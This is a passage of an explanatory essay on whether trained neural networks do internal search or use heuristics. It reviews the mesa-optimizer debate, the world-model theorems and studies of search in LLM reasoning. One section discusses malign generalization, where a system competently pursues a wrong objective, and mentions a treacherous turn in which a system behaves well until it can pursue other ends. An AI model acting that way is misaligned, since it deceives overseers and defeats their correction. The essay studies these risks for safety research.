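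In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) thought this definition left out too much, and divided optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try any option and get a score for it, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one path through the world, and every action along the way counts. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, contrasts the missile with an example of selection, a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back until they found the target. A chess program does both, since it has one game to play but compares many moves before making each one.

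Demski could not find a sharp boundary between selection and control. Perfect feedback does not distinguish them, because game-tree search is selection but relies on rough evaluations, and a thermostat is a controller but could have a perfect thermometer. Whether the work is done in advance or live is a better criterion, but evolution works live and still seems to be selection. Demski also suggests that a search turns into control when its evaluations come to require infinite resources. It then has to produce one good answer from whatever it can learn about the objective, and by that standard Gauss–Jordan elimination is control.

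Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, judges how search-like a process is by how many candidates it evaluates before returning one. Typical runs of A* and gradient descent evaluate millions, so they are central examples of search. A thermostat and Gauss–Jordan elimination evaluate none. Five steps of gradient descent are "not very search-like", even with a billion parameters, because whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal contributed most to finding the solution.

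In reply to Vendrov, the alignment researcher John Wentworth defined general search as a process that takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. Wentworth regards listing actions and evaluating their consequences as one very inefficient way to do this. Gradient descent uses slopes instead, and other methods reuse the solutions to smaller problems or drop some constraints to get a rough guide to the full problem. People solving problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

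Another commenter objected that this definition was far too broad, since it seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. That rules out any lookup table small enough to build, but a general policy that can clear any block in any arrangement might still qualify, even though it doesn't compare plans. Vendrov pointed out that Gauss–Jordan elimination would qualify too.

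| | Looks through a space | Selection or control | Candidates evaluated | General problem solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Control | None | No |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination | Doubtful | Closer to control | None | Yes, if linear equations are broad enough |
| A* with perfect estimates | Yes | Selection | Few | Yes, if it can estimate for any destination |
| Five steps of gradient descent | Yes | Selection | Six points | Yes, for any smooth objective |

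The working definition used so far, which requires a system to generate candidates, score them and choose by score, is closest to Vendrov's. Gradient descent is an awkward case for this definition, because it generates six points here but returns the last one without comparing their scores. It qualifies only if measuring a slope counts as comparing nearby points. Wentworth's definition suits questions about what a system can do, but questions about how the system does it need a definition that refers to candidates and scores.

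### How search shrinks as its estimates improve

Search is a matter of degree if we measure it by the number of candidates considered. Suppose A* has to reach a square ten steps to the east on an open grid that extends in every direction. The table below shows how many squares it extends paths from when its estimate of the remaining distance is a given fraction of the true distance and it breaks ties in favour of squares nearer the goal.

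| Estimate as a share of the true distance | Squares extended |
|---|---|
| 0 (breadth-first search) | 181 |
| 25 per cent | 89 |
| 50 per cent | 43 |
| 75 per cent | 17 |
| 100 per cent | 10 |

With perfect estimates, the program never follows a wrong turn, but it still scores 31 squares, 21 of which lie beside its route. If it stored a direction for each square instead of a distance, it wouldn't need to compare squares at all and would be a reactive policy. Gradient descent can similarly shrink to a single step. In the example with x and y, a step of 0.25 times the slope lands exactly on (3, 2) from any starting point. As Vendrov puts it, "an infinitely efficient search is just optimal control".

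A planner can search less if its heuristic estimates the distance to the goal more accurately, but those estimates also take computation. On an open grid, a short formula gives the exact distance. For NP-hard problems with reasonably short solutions, no fast program can always give the exact distance unless P equals NP, because a planner could use such a program to solve every problem quickly by repeatedly moving to the neighboring state closest to the goal. A learned policy for these problems therefore has to make mistakes or retain some search.

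How much a system's performance depends on comparing alternatives is therefore a better question than whether it searches. For Leela Chess Zero, researchers can measure this by comparing tournament results with and without its search tree. This is harder when any search takes place inside a single network, because they first have to find the part to switch off.

### Changing the goal or the layout

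No input can distinguish two programs that compute the same function. An experimenter who can only observe behaviour has to find situations where a policy built on training regularities and a search would probably give different answers.

Psychologists who study animal learning have a standard test of this kind, called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, while the rat is away from the lever, they make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. They return the rat to the lever but deliver no food, so it can't learn anything new about what pressing does. If the rat presses less from the start, it must be using what it knows about the outcome, whereas if it keeps pressing, it is acting from habit. Habitual pressing is more common after long training.

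The equivalent for an artificial system is to change the goal, or the layout, and see whether its behaviour adapts before it has had a chance to retrain. The two changes test different kinds of knowledge:

| System in a maze without loops | New goal | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Table of moves towards one exit | Fails | Fails |
| Table of moves for every pair of squares | Adapts | Fails |
| Search with an old map | Adapts | Fails |
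| Search with an up-to-date map | Adapts | Adapts |
| Keeping one hand on the wall | Adapts | Adapts |

As the last row shows, a system can adapt to both changes without searching, so adapting shows that it is flexible but not that it searches. The two-rule policy for clearing a block also adapts immediately when it is given a different block to clear, because its features take the goal as an input.

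Failing the test is not conclusive either, because a system that searches with an outdated map or a fixed objective will also fail. The test is most useful when the change breaks the regularities a short rule could exploit but leaves the problem easy to solve by search. Switching from ordinary chess to the variant Horde was a change of this kind, and the network trained on ordinary chess came last.

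### More time, and scores inside the system

Another test is to give the system more time. A search can use the extra time to examine more candidates, which is why Braun's chess network kept getting stronger with more simulations. More time cannot improve the answer of a finished calculation, such as Gauss–Jordan elimination that has already produced x = 3 and y = 2.

However, extra time also helps any procedure that would otherwise stop too early. Levesque's carrying procedure never compares answers, but someone using it will still get the wrong total if interrupted after eight of the ten columns. Similarly, a network that follows one chain of subgoals may need more layers for a longer chain. The Sokoban network's plans also improved with extra time, which showed that it was computing something useful but not that it was comparing routes. The test can also miss search, because a network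 that makes a single pass cannot use extra time even if it compares alternatives within that pass.

The most direct test for telling search from heuristics is to look for a comparison between candidates. An experimenter would need to find representations of at least two candidates and a quantity attached to each that predicts which one the system picks. Changing only that quantity should then change the choice.

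Even this test is too easy to pass, because every network that scores its possible outputs has such quantities. In a search over plans, a plan's score must also depend on its predicted result. An experimenter could check this by altering the predicted result at the end of one plan, without changing its first step, and seeing whether the score and the choice change accordingly. The Sokoban network comes close to passing for the route of a single box, but the experiments on Leela's network do not show what determines a line's strength.

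### The world-model theorem

Behaviour can reveal more about a system's knowledge than about its method. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can estimate, from its choices alone, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The paper calls such an estimate a world model.

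They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the whole state and does not act at random. It accepts goals made of subgoals, which specify something that must be true now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require a sequence of subgoals, and it can offer several sequences, any of which will do. Its depth n is the length of its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − d times as often as the best possible agent, where d is its failure rate. The error in the reconstructed probabilities is then limited:

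```
error ≤ sqrt( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − d)) )
```

For a true probability of 0.3 and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most 0.098 for goals of depth 50 and 0.022 for goals of depth 1,000. Even with a failure rate of 90 per cent, the error is at most 0.065 for goals of depth 1,000.

The proof works by asking the agent to bet. Suppose that a stiff door opens on 30 per cent of pushes, and an experimenter wants to learn this figure from the agent:

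1. Offer the agent a choice of two goals. It can press a red button and then push the door 20 times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a green button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than k times.
2. Record which button it presses, and repeat for every k from 0 to 20.
3. Find where the agent switches from green to red. At k = 5, red would succeed 42 per cent of the time and green 58 per cent. At k = 6, red would succeed 61 per cent of the time.

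A perfect agent's switch therefore falls between five and six openings out of 20, which puts the probability at roughly 0.25 to 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 30 per cent could switch one question earlier, because 42 is more than 70 per cent of 58. More pushes make the estimate more precise.

The agent needs to be competent only at the roughly n goals used in these questions. Richens and colleagues also show that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the next step, since an optimal agent's choices may then reveal nothing about the probabilities.

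An experiment with 20 states and five actions used trained agents that failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The reconstruction still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random or see only part of the state. The failure rate must then be below 50 per cent, because otherwise an agent that chose between each pair of goals by tossing a coin could qualify. Cifuentes also points out that the questions require little skill. An agent with unlimited time can achieve its chosen goal as often as possible by acting at random after its first action, so it only has to judge which of two outcomes is more likely. If the goals refer to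 what the agent observes instead of the true state, even an optimal agent may not need to know the true probabilities.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that a suboptimal policy that responds only to the current state and goal cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level at every depth. This does not contradict the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it limits how far the theorem can be extended. They propose testing one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For a transition probability of 0.3, a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 5 per cent, their limit on the error is 0.023, compared with 0.095 from the original formula. However, their procedure needs the true probability to certify a transition, so it checks an agent's knowledge of a world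 that the examiner already understands.

### Why a world model is not yet search

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. In the door example, the experimenter reconstructs the model. The agent only gives 21 answers, and it could have stored all of them in a table.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) makes the same point for a single objective. If an observer initially knows nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning its optimal policy provides exactly n log m bits of information about it, for a very broad class of rewards. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A lookup table for the policy takes the same number of bits to store and contains all of this information, but it cannot compare options.

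Cifuentes shows that the number of goals in the theorem grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table could not cover them all. A capable general agent must therefore compress its answers, but as with Ginsberg's count of situations, search is only one way to do that. Demski's missile may use another, since it could track its target with a simple model of the world and steer by a formula.

Agents can also have a good model and use it poorly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes tests in which AI agents could consult a simulator before acting. The simulator was exact for tasks that required a series of actions. Many failures occurred because the agents gave it vague or ambiguous instructions. The tests show that having a model and searching with it are separate abilities, though they may understate what the best agents could do because they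 did not include Claude or Gemini models.

### What depends on the label

Much of the interest in search comes from the worry that a trained system might competently pursue the wrong objective. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett argues that a system can do this without searching. His example is a simulated lunar lander. In training, every landing pad lies between two flags and is painted red, and the lander learns to respond to the colour:

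```
red to the left:     left thruster 45%, right thruster 50%
red to the right:    left thruster 50%, right thruster 45%
red directly below:  both thrusters 35%
```

If someone then paints a crater red and the pad blue, the lander will touch down smoothly in the crater. The agent in Hubinger and colleagues' example, which learned to reach red doors, fails in the same way, but the lander has only three rules and no stored objective.

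Barnett thinks a much more capable system could have the same structure, with a list of conditions that determines which subroutine to run. The subroutines could prove theorems or compute the fastest route to Paris. One reader objected that computing a route is search, but withdrew the objection after Barnett explained that the subroutines might search perfectly well and the fault would be in the list of conditions that calls them.

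Hubinger replied that such a system is an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation, and that an objective made of several pieces is natural and fairly easy to read. Barnett answered that one could similarly describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of whatever its code outputs, and that this description would add nothing to the code. Hubinger was more concerned about systems whose objectives change as a result of their own optimization. He also thought that only a system that uses optimization would be robust enough to pose a serious risk, though he was uncertain.

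Barnett and Hubinger agree about what the lander would do, but their disagreement matters for inspection. An inspector who relied on a tool for detecting stored objectives would find none in the lander and might conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Testing the lander with a blue pad would expose the problem whatever anyone called it. One reply to *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow* therefore suggests treating a network as having goals whenever that is a useful way to interpret its behaviour, whether or not it searches. Hubinger and colleagues have a related concept, the behavioural objective, which an observer infers from what a system does. They note that a bottle cap's behavioural objective is just to behave like a bottle cap. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

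Knowing whether a system uses heuristics or search does help predict how it will fail. Demski suggests that a control process without search could be severely misaligned, but not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can succeed at something else. The two kinds of system would also respond differently to obstacles. If a ridge stood between the lander and the red crater, a lander following Barnett's three rules would fly into the ridge, while one that searched with the same wrong objective and an accurate map would go around it.

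## Whether training favours heuristics or search

Hubinger and colleagues sketched a simple mathematical model of when training would favour search over responses prepared in advance. In the model, this depends mainly on how varied the situations the network faces are.

### A model of the trade-off

The model measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining possibilities. Picking the best of 1,024 candidates takes ten bits, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 to one. Training is assumed to settle on the value of x that maximizes:

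```
(P − f(x)) / N  +  x
```

- P is the total number of bits that training supplies, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- N is the number of different situations.
- x is the number of bits that the trained network adds by searching in each situation.
- f(x) is the number of training bits it takes to produce a network that can search this well. It cannot exceed P.

Training uses the remaining P − f(x) bits to tune the network's responses. Training must divide these bits among N situations, whereas the network can apply all x bits of its search to whichever situation it is in.

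Hubinger and colleagues give no figures, so suppose that P = 10,000 and f(x) = x². The best x is then N/2, up to a limit of 100, where building the search uses up all the training.

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits from tuning | Bits from search | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 495 | 10 | 505 | 500 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

Search improves the total by 1 per cent with 20 situations but doubles it with 200, at which point the network relies only on search. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in evolution. Plants use simple policies because evolution has to spread its tuning over a huge range of situations, while animals with nervous systems can do some of the optimizing themselves.

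Longer training has the opposite effect. With 200 situations and ten times as many training bits, the best x is still 100, but tuning now adds 450 bits in each situation.

### Heuristics that serve many situations

The model assumes that each situation requires a completely distinct policy. This excludes heuristics shared across situations, so the model in effect compares search with a lookup table.

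Suppose instead that each heuristic serves 20 of the 200 situations. Training then tunes for only ten groups of situations, so the effective N is 10. The best x falls from 100 to 5, and the total rises to 1,002.5 bits. Without search the total would be 1,000 bits, so search improves it by 0.25 per cent instead of doubling it.

The figure of 20 is arbitrary. If it stayed fixed, search would regain its advantage in an environment with 4,000 situations, where the effective N would be 200 again. Whether search regains its advantage depends on whether the number of heuristics must grow with the number of situations. It need not grow for clearing a block, because two rules cover every arrangement of any number of blocks.

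One commenter on the argument proposed a game at the other extreme. In the single-player version, the player starts with a random string and adds an A or a B on each of ten turns. After each addition, a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that looks random, replaces the string with its output. The player wins if the final string, written in binary, starts with a 1. No rule of thumb for choosing the letters is known, but about half of all sequences win, so a program that tries whole sequences needs only two attempts on average. Chess seems to lie in between, since networks without a search tree play it well but miss many long checkmates.

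*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) varied something close to N in small transformers. In one experiment, each training sequence was a series of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network had to predict the next ball. It could memorize the D urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it could use a formula that works for any urn. The formula adds one to the count of each colour and takes the proportions. If there are eight colours and four of the first 12 balls are red, the formula gives red a probability of (4 + 1) / (12 + 8), or 25 per cent.

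As D grew, the networks switched from memorizing to using the formula. For intermediate values of D, longer training moved them back to memorizing, much as a larger P favours tuning in the model. Wurgaft and colleagues explain both shifts as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts the data and how complex it is. But the formula is a compact rule that compares no candidates, and more variety favoured it because such a rule was available.

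Two other simplifications in the model favour search. First, f(x) does not depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general procedure that looks much the same in any environment, but a searching network also has to predict what its actions will do, and it has more to learn in a more varied environment. Second, the model addresses the computation needed to run the search only in a footnote, which notes that limited computation puts some maximum on x. A search with no heuristics has to examine about 2^x candidates to gain x bits, which is more than 10^30 candidates for x = 100. If the network can examine only 1,024 candidates, x stops at 10, and the total for 200 distinct situations falls from 100 bits to 59.5. Search still helps, but 49.5 of those bits then come from tuning.

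### Short to write but expensive to run

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Vendrov objects that a short program can take a lot of computation to run. An extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. For ten items, this takes 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers often prefer short programs because their time costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights of a network that performs a fixed amount of computation. Vendrov imagines a network limited to 50 successive steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and asks which weights make the best use of that computation.

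Within such a budget, computation spent on search is unavailable for anything else. A network that evaluates ten moves separately can spend at most a tenth of its computation on each, so search helps only if ten rough evaluations are better than one thorough judgement. Chessformer's results suggest that they often are not. Comparing the values of all legal moves took 20 times as much computation as choosing a move directly, and gained 92 Elo points.

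Vendrov limits the claim to the comparison of candidates, so gradient descent could still produce a goal-directed controller, such as an elaborate thermostat. Vendrov also allows that training might produce search in environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where heuristics would be no more efficient than search.

Wentworth replied that search need not take so much computation, because there are general-purpose ways of generating heuristics. One is to drop some of a problem's constraints. For example, a planner that ignores the walls of a maze can estimate the remaining distance by counting the rows and columns still to cross. Such heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal, so a planner can reuse them for many goals.

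Wentworth also pointed out that search is recursive. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a route to Sacramento, and the same procedure can solve both problems. A network that stored one procedure and ran it with different goals would be more compact than one that stored a separate procedure for each subproblem.

Vendrov thought the first argument was strong, and became substantially more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks, despite the compute needed to run it. But Vendrov expected the recursive structure to matter only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, not in transformers.

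Wentworth and Vendrov continued to disagree about which kind of simplicity training favours. Wentworth argued that a policy needing fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the weights implement it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov replied that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm, a measure of size, which is different from having a short description. Vendrov added that if large networks had short descriptions, people should be able to shrink them by a factor of ten or more, but that in 2022 performance collapsed beyond a factor of about two. One commenter thought a factor of two was already a large effect. The compression evidence does not settle the matter, because combinations of weights may be free to vary even when no individual weight can be deleted.

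### Penalties on length, time and depth

Whether search is simple depends on what the measure of simplicity counts. Suppose a chess program considers 30 moves in each position and looks eight moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move. It reaches 30^8, or about 656 billion, final positions.

| What training penalizes or limits | Cost of this search |
|---|---|
| Description length | The length of the program, however long it runs |
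| Length plus log of running time | The same, plus about 39 bits |
| Total computation | At least 656 billion evaluations |
| Circuit depth | One evaluation, plus about 40 rounds of comparisons |

The second measure comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, who added the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This measure hardly penalizes search, so it does little to address the objection about running time. A penalty of 39 bits is equivalent to less than five characters of program text, and each additional move of look-ahead adds only about five bits.

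A limit on total computation is far stricter. Chessformer uses 7.6 billion operations to choose a move. Even if this search used only one operation per position, it would need 86 times as many.

Depth counts only the operations that must run in sequence. A wide enough circuit could evaluate all 656 billion positions at once, then find the best of each group of 30 in five rounds of pairwise comparisons, and repeat this for each of the eight moves. A limit on depth alone would therefore allow the search, but real networks also have limited width.

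Hubinger and colleagues speculate that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. They expect a penalty on running time to favour heuristics that training computes in advance. They also warn that if search arises anyway, the same penalty could favour searching for the wrong objective, because a rough substitute for the training objective may take less computation to pursue. They give the example of people, who care directly about food and pain, whereas a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

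Evolution was under unusually strong pressure to compress because it selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, far too little to list the brain's connections, which number in the tens of trillions or more. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck. Vendrov concludes that the human ability to plan is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce. One reader objected that search seems central to human abilities whatever the genome's size, and Vendrov replied that human success owes more to language and accumulated culture than to individual reasoning.

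### Loops in a network with fixed layers

A search program is short because it contains a loop, which the programmer writes once and the computer repeats. In a feed-forward network, information passes through each layer only once, so the network needs a separate copy of the loop's contents for every repetition. If the contents take 2,000 bits, 50 repetitions take 100,000 bits. Gradient descent must also find each copy separately, because improving one layer does not change the others. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, but within a layer it does so in parallel, so one application cannot build on the result of another.

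A recurrent network can store the search loop once and run it repeatedly. Hubinger and colleagues expected this kind of memory to favour search, partly because the computation can continue after the network's first output. The evidence from games fits this expectation. The Sokoban network that selects between competing routes is recurrent, while Leela's network is not, and researchers have found look-ahead in it but no clear comparison of values. But the two networks were trained on different games, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of recurrence. Sokoban levels also vary a great deal and offer few shortcuts, and Vendrov expected search to appear under those conditions.

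Training may not find a procedure even when the network has the capacity to implement it. Gradient descent moves in small steps that improve performance, and a partial search procedure may perform no better than none. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests models on star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. In a single forward pass, the model has to name the first node on the branch that ends at a given target. All the branches look alike, so it can beat chance only by tracing several connections. The researchers trained each model on one branch length at a time and gave no credit for partial progress.

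A small transformer learned to trace three steps, and the much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, managed seven with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing, yet some that had learned five steps could handle up to eight. This shows that the models could carry out the longer computation but did not learn it when trained on it directly. Earlier work had found that small transformers can learn at least 15 steps if the training data also include easier problems, which let them extend a short procedure one step at a time.

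The small transformer's attention suggests that it works backward from the target. In a star graph, this leaves only one path to follow, so the procedure is not search under the working definition. The ceiling is therefore a limit on sequential computation of any kind, which search would also need.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) used graphs in which paths can branch and merge. A six-layer transformer failed on longer paths when trained on ordinary random graphs, most of which need only one or two steps of look-ahead. It became almost perfect when the researchers designed the training graphs so that shortcuts did not work. It had learned to keep a set of reachable nodes for every node and to merge these sets at each layer. This is close to breadth-first search from every node at once, and the distance it covers can grow exponentially with the number of layers. However,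 larger graphs were harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help.

### When harder problems favour heuristics

The training data can also push a network towards a heuristic even when the network could implement the correct algorithm. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to say which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can, with the right weights, solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L steps apart (nine steps for two layers). They also proved that, with non-negative weights, it cannot solve every graph beyond that limit.

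A standard two-layer transformer was nearly perfect at predicting whether two nodes were connected in random graphs like those it had trained on. But it failed almost completely on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, although no path in them is longer than nine steps. It had relied on a heuristic, predicting that two nodes were connected if both had many neighbours. This usually works on random graphs, but it doesn't take into account where the connections lead.

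The transformer learned the heuristic because too many of its training graphs had paths longer than nine steps. On those graphs, the correct algorithm runs out of layers and misses connections that the heuristic gets right, so training strengthens the heuristic. When Ye and colleagues removed these graphs, the same kind of transformer learned a method that also worked on the chains. Removing graphs with shorter paths as well can be harmful. A one-layer network can handle paths of three steps, but it did not learn to when its training graphs had paths of at most two.

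This conflicts with the simplest reading of Hubinger and colleagues' model, which is that more demanding environments push training towards search. If the network has a fixed depth, adding problems that need more layers than it has can push training towards heuristics instead. The algorithm in this experiment repeats a calculation and does not compare plans, but a learned search would run out of layers in the same way.

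### Reasoning written out before the answer

Since 2024, developers have trained language models to write out long passages of reasoning before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the model can apply the same weights repeatedly, as a recurrent network does. This removes much of the argument against search that relies on models having a fixed number of layers. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the steps backward from the target, the models learned 20-step problems after only 20 weight updates.

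Written search still takes many tokens. If each position allows 30 moves, looking two moves ahead means considering 930 positions. At 20 tokens each, that takes 18,600 tokens, and a third move brings the total to more than half a million. A model that searches in writing therefore needs good heuristics to decide what to write about.

There is good evidence that trying options and backtracking in written reasoning can be useful. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examined why some language models improve much more than others under reinforcement learning, using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Models improved more if they already tended to check their results, abandon failing attempts, set subgoals and work backward. A small amount of training on examples of these habits allowed weaker models to improve too, which suggests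 that the habits help cause the improvement. Of these habits, checking and backtracking mattered most in Countdown.

Much apparent reconsideration in written reasoning does not change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) divided written reasoning into the part up to the first candidate answer and the part after it. Most later reflections confirmed the first answer, and generally fewer than 2 per cent replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. These figures do not cover alternatives considered before the first answer, when most of any real search may take place.

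Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, looked at whether models explore systematically. On puzzles and standard computing tasks, models skipped branches, backtracked to the wrong place and repeated attempts that had already failed. One model, trying to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, repeated the same loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens.

The same paper gives a formula for how such lapses add up. Suppose that a problem is a tree of two-way choices with depth d, that m of its endpoints are solutions, and that the model keeps both options in view at each choice with probability q. Its chance of finding a solution is:

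```
1 − (1 − q^(d − 1))^m
```

If q is 90 per cent, the chances are:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 20 | 14 per cent | 77 per cent |
| 40 | 2 per cent | 15 per cent |

An unsystematic search can therefore look almost perfect on shallow problems with many solutions, then fail on deeper ones. The calculation assumes a constant lapse rate, so with better models the decline could start at much greater depths.

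### Deep lines that barely affect the move

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether the search a model writes out determines its choice. Language models played four-in-a-row, in which players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, another language model converted 9,696 passages of reasoning into trees of the moves they mentioned.

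Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also did better when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, which enlarged its trees without changing its weights. But the benefit came from considering more first moves. Once the researchers accounted for that, looking further ahead did not predict a higher win rate. The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, compared with an estimate of four to six for human players. (The human figure comes from a statistical model of people's choices, so the comparison is rough.)

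Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each choice from the tree. One method scored the position right after each first move and ignored the rest of the tree. Another scored the positions at the ends of the lines and worked backward, assuming that each player would choose their best reply. The first method was better at predicting every language model's moves. When only one method was right, it was the first in 1,236 cases and the second in 512. In an earlier study, the second method had better predicted human choices.

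To test cause and effect, they deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and asked for a new move:

| Parts deleted | Moves that changed (per cent) |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0–2.1 |
| The final decision and the largest rejected branch | 0.0–1.2 |
| The final decision and the whole chosen branch | 32.0–60.2 |
| The same, with paragraphs about the first move restored | 2.5–4.5 |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored as well | 2.1–3.7 |

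The written reasoning clearly affects the model's choice, but the deeper lines have almost no further effect once the model has the paragraphs about the first move. This is still search by the working definition, but it is only one move deep and relies on a heuristic judgement of each position.

The deeper lines might matter more than these results suggest. A paragraph about the first move could contain an evaluation based on searching further ahead, so deleting the later paragraphs might not remove the influence of the deeper lines. Counting the opponent's unblocked rows of three is also a way to account for the next move without writing it out, and models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

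Ignoring deep lines may be sensible if a model often makes mistakes when predicting positions several moves ahead, because its initial evaluation of a move could then be more reliable than the result of a long calculation. Chen and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason models ignore deep lines. Another is that transformers have trouble carrying values back through a tree that is spread over a long text. If so, rewarding models for using their deeper lines, instead of only for winning, might give the written search more influence on the moves they choose.
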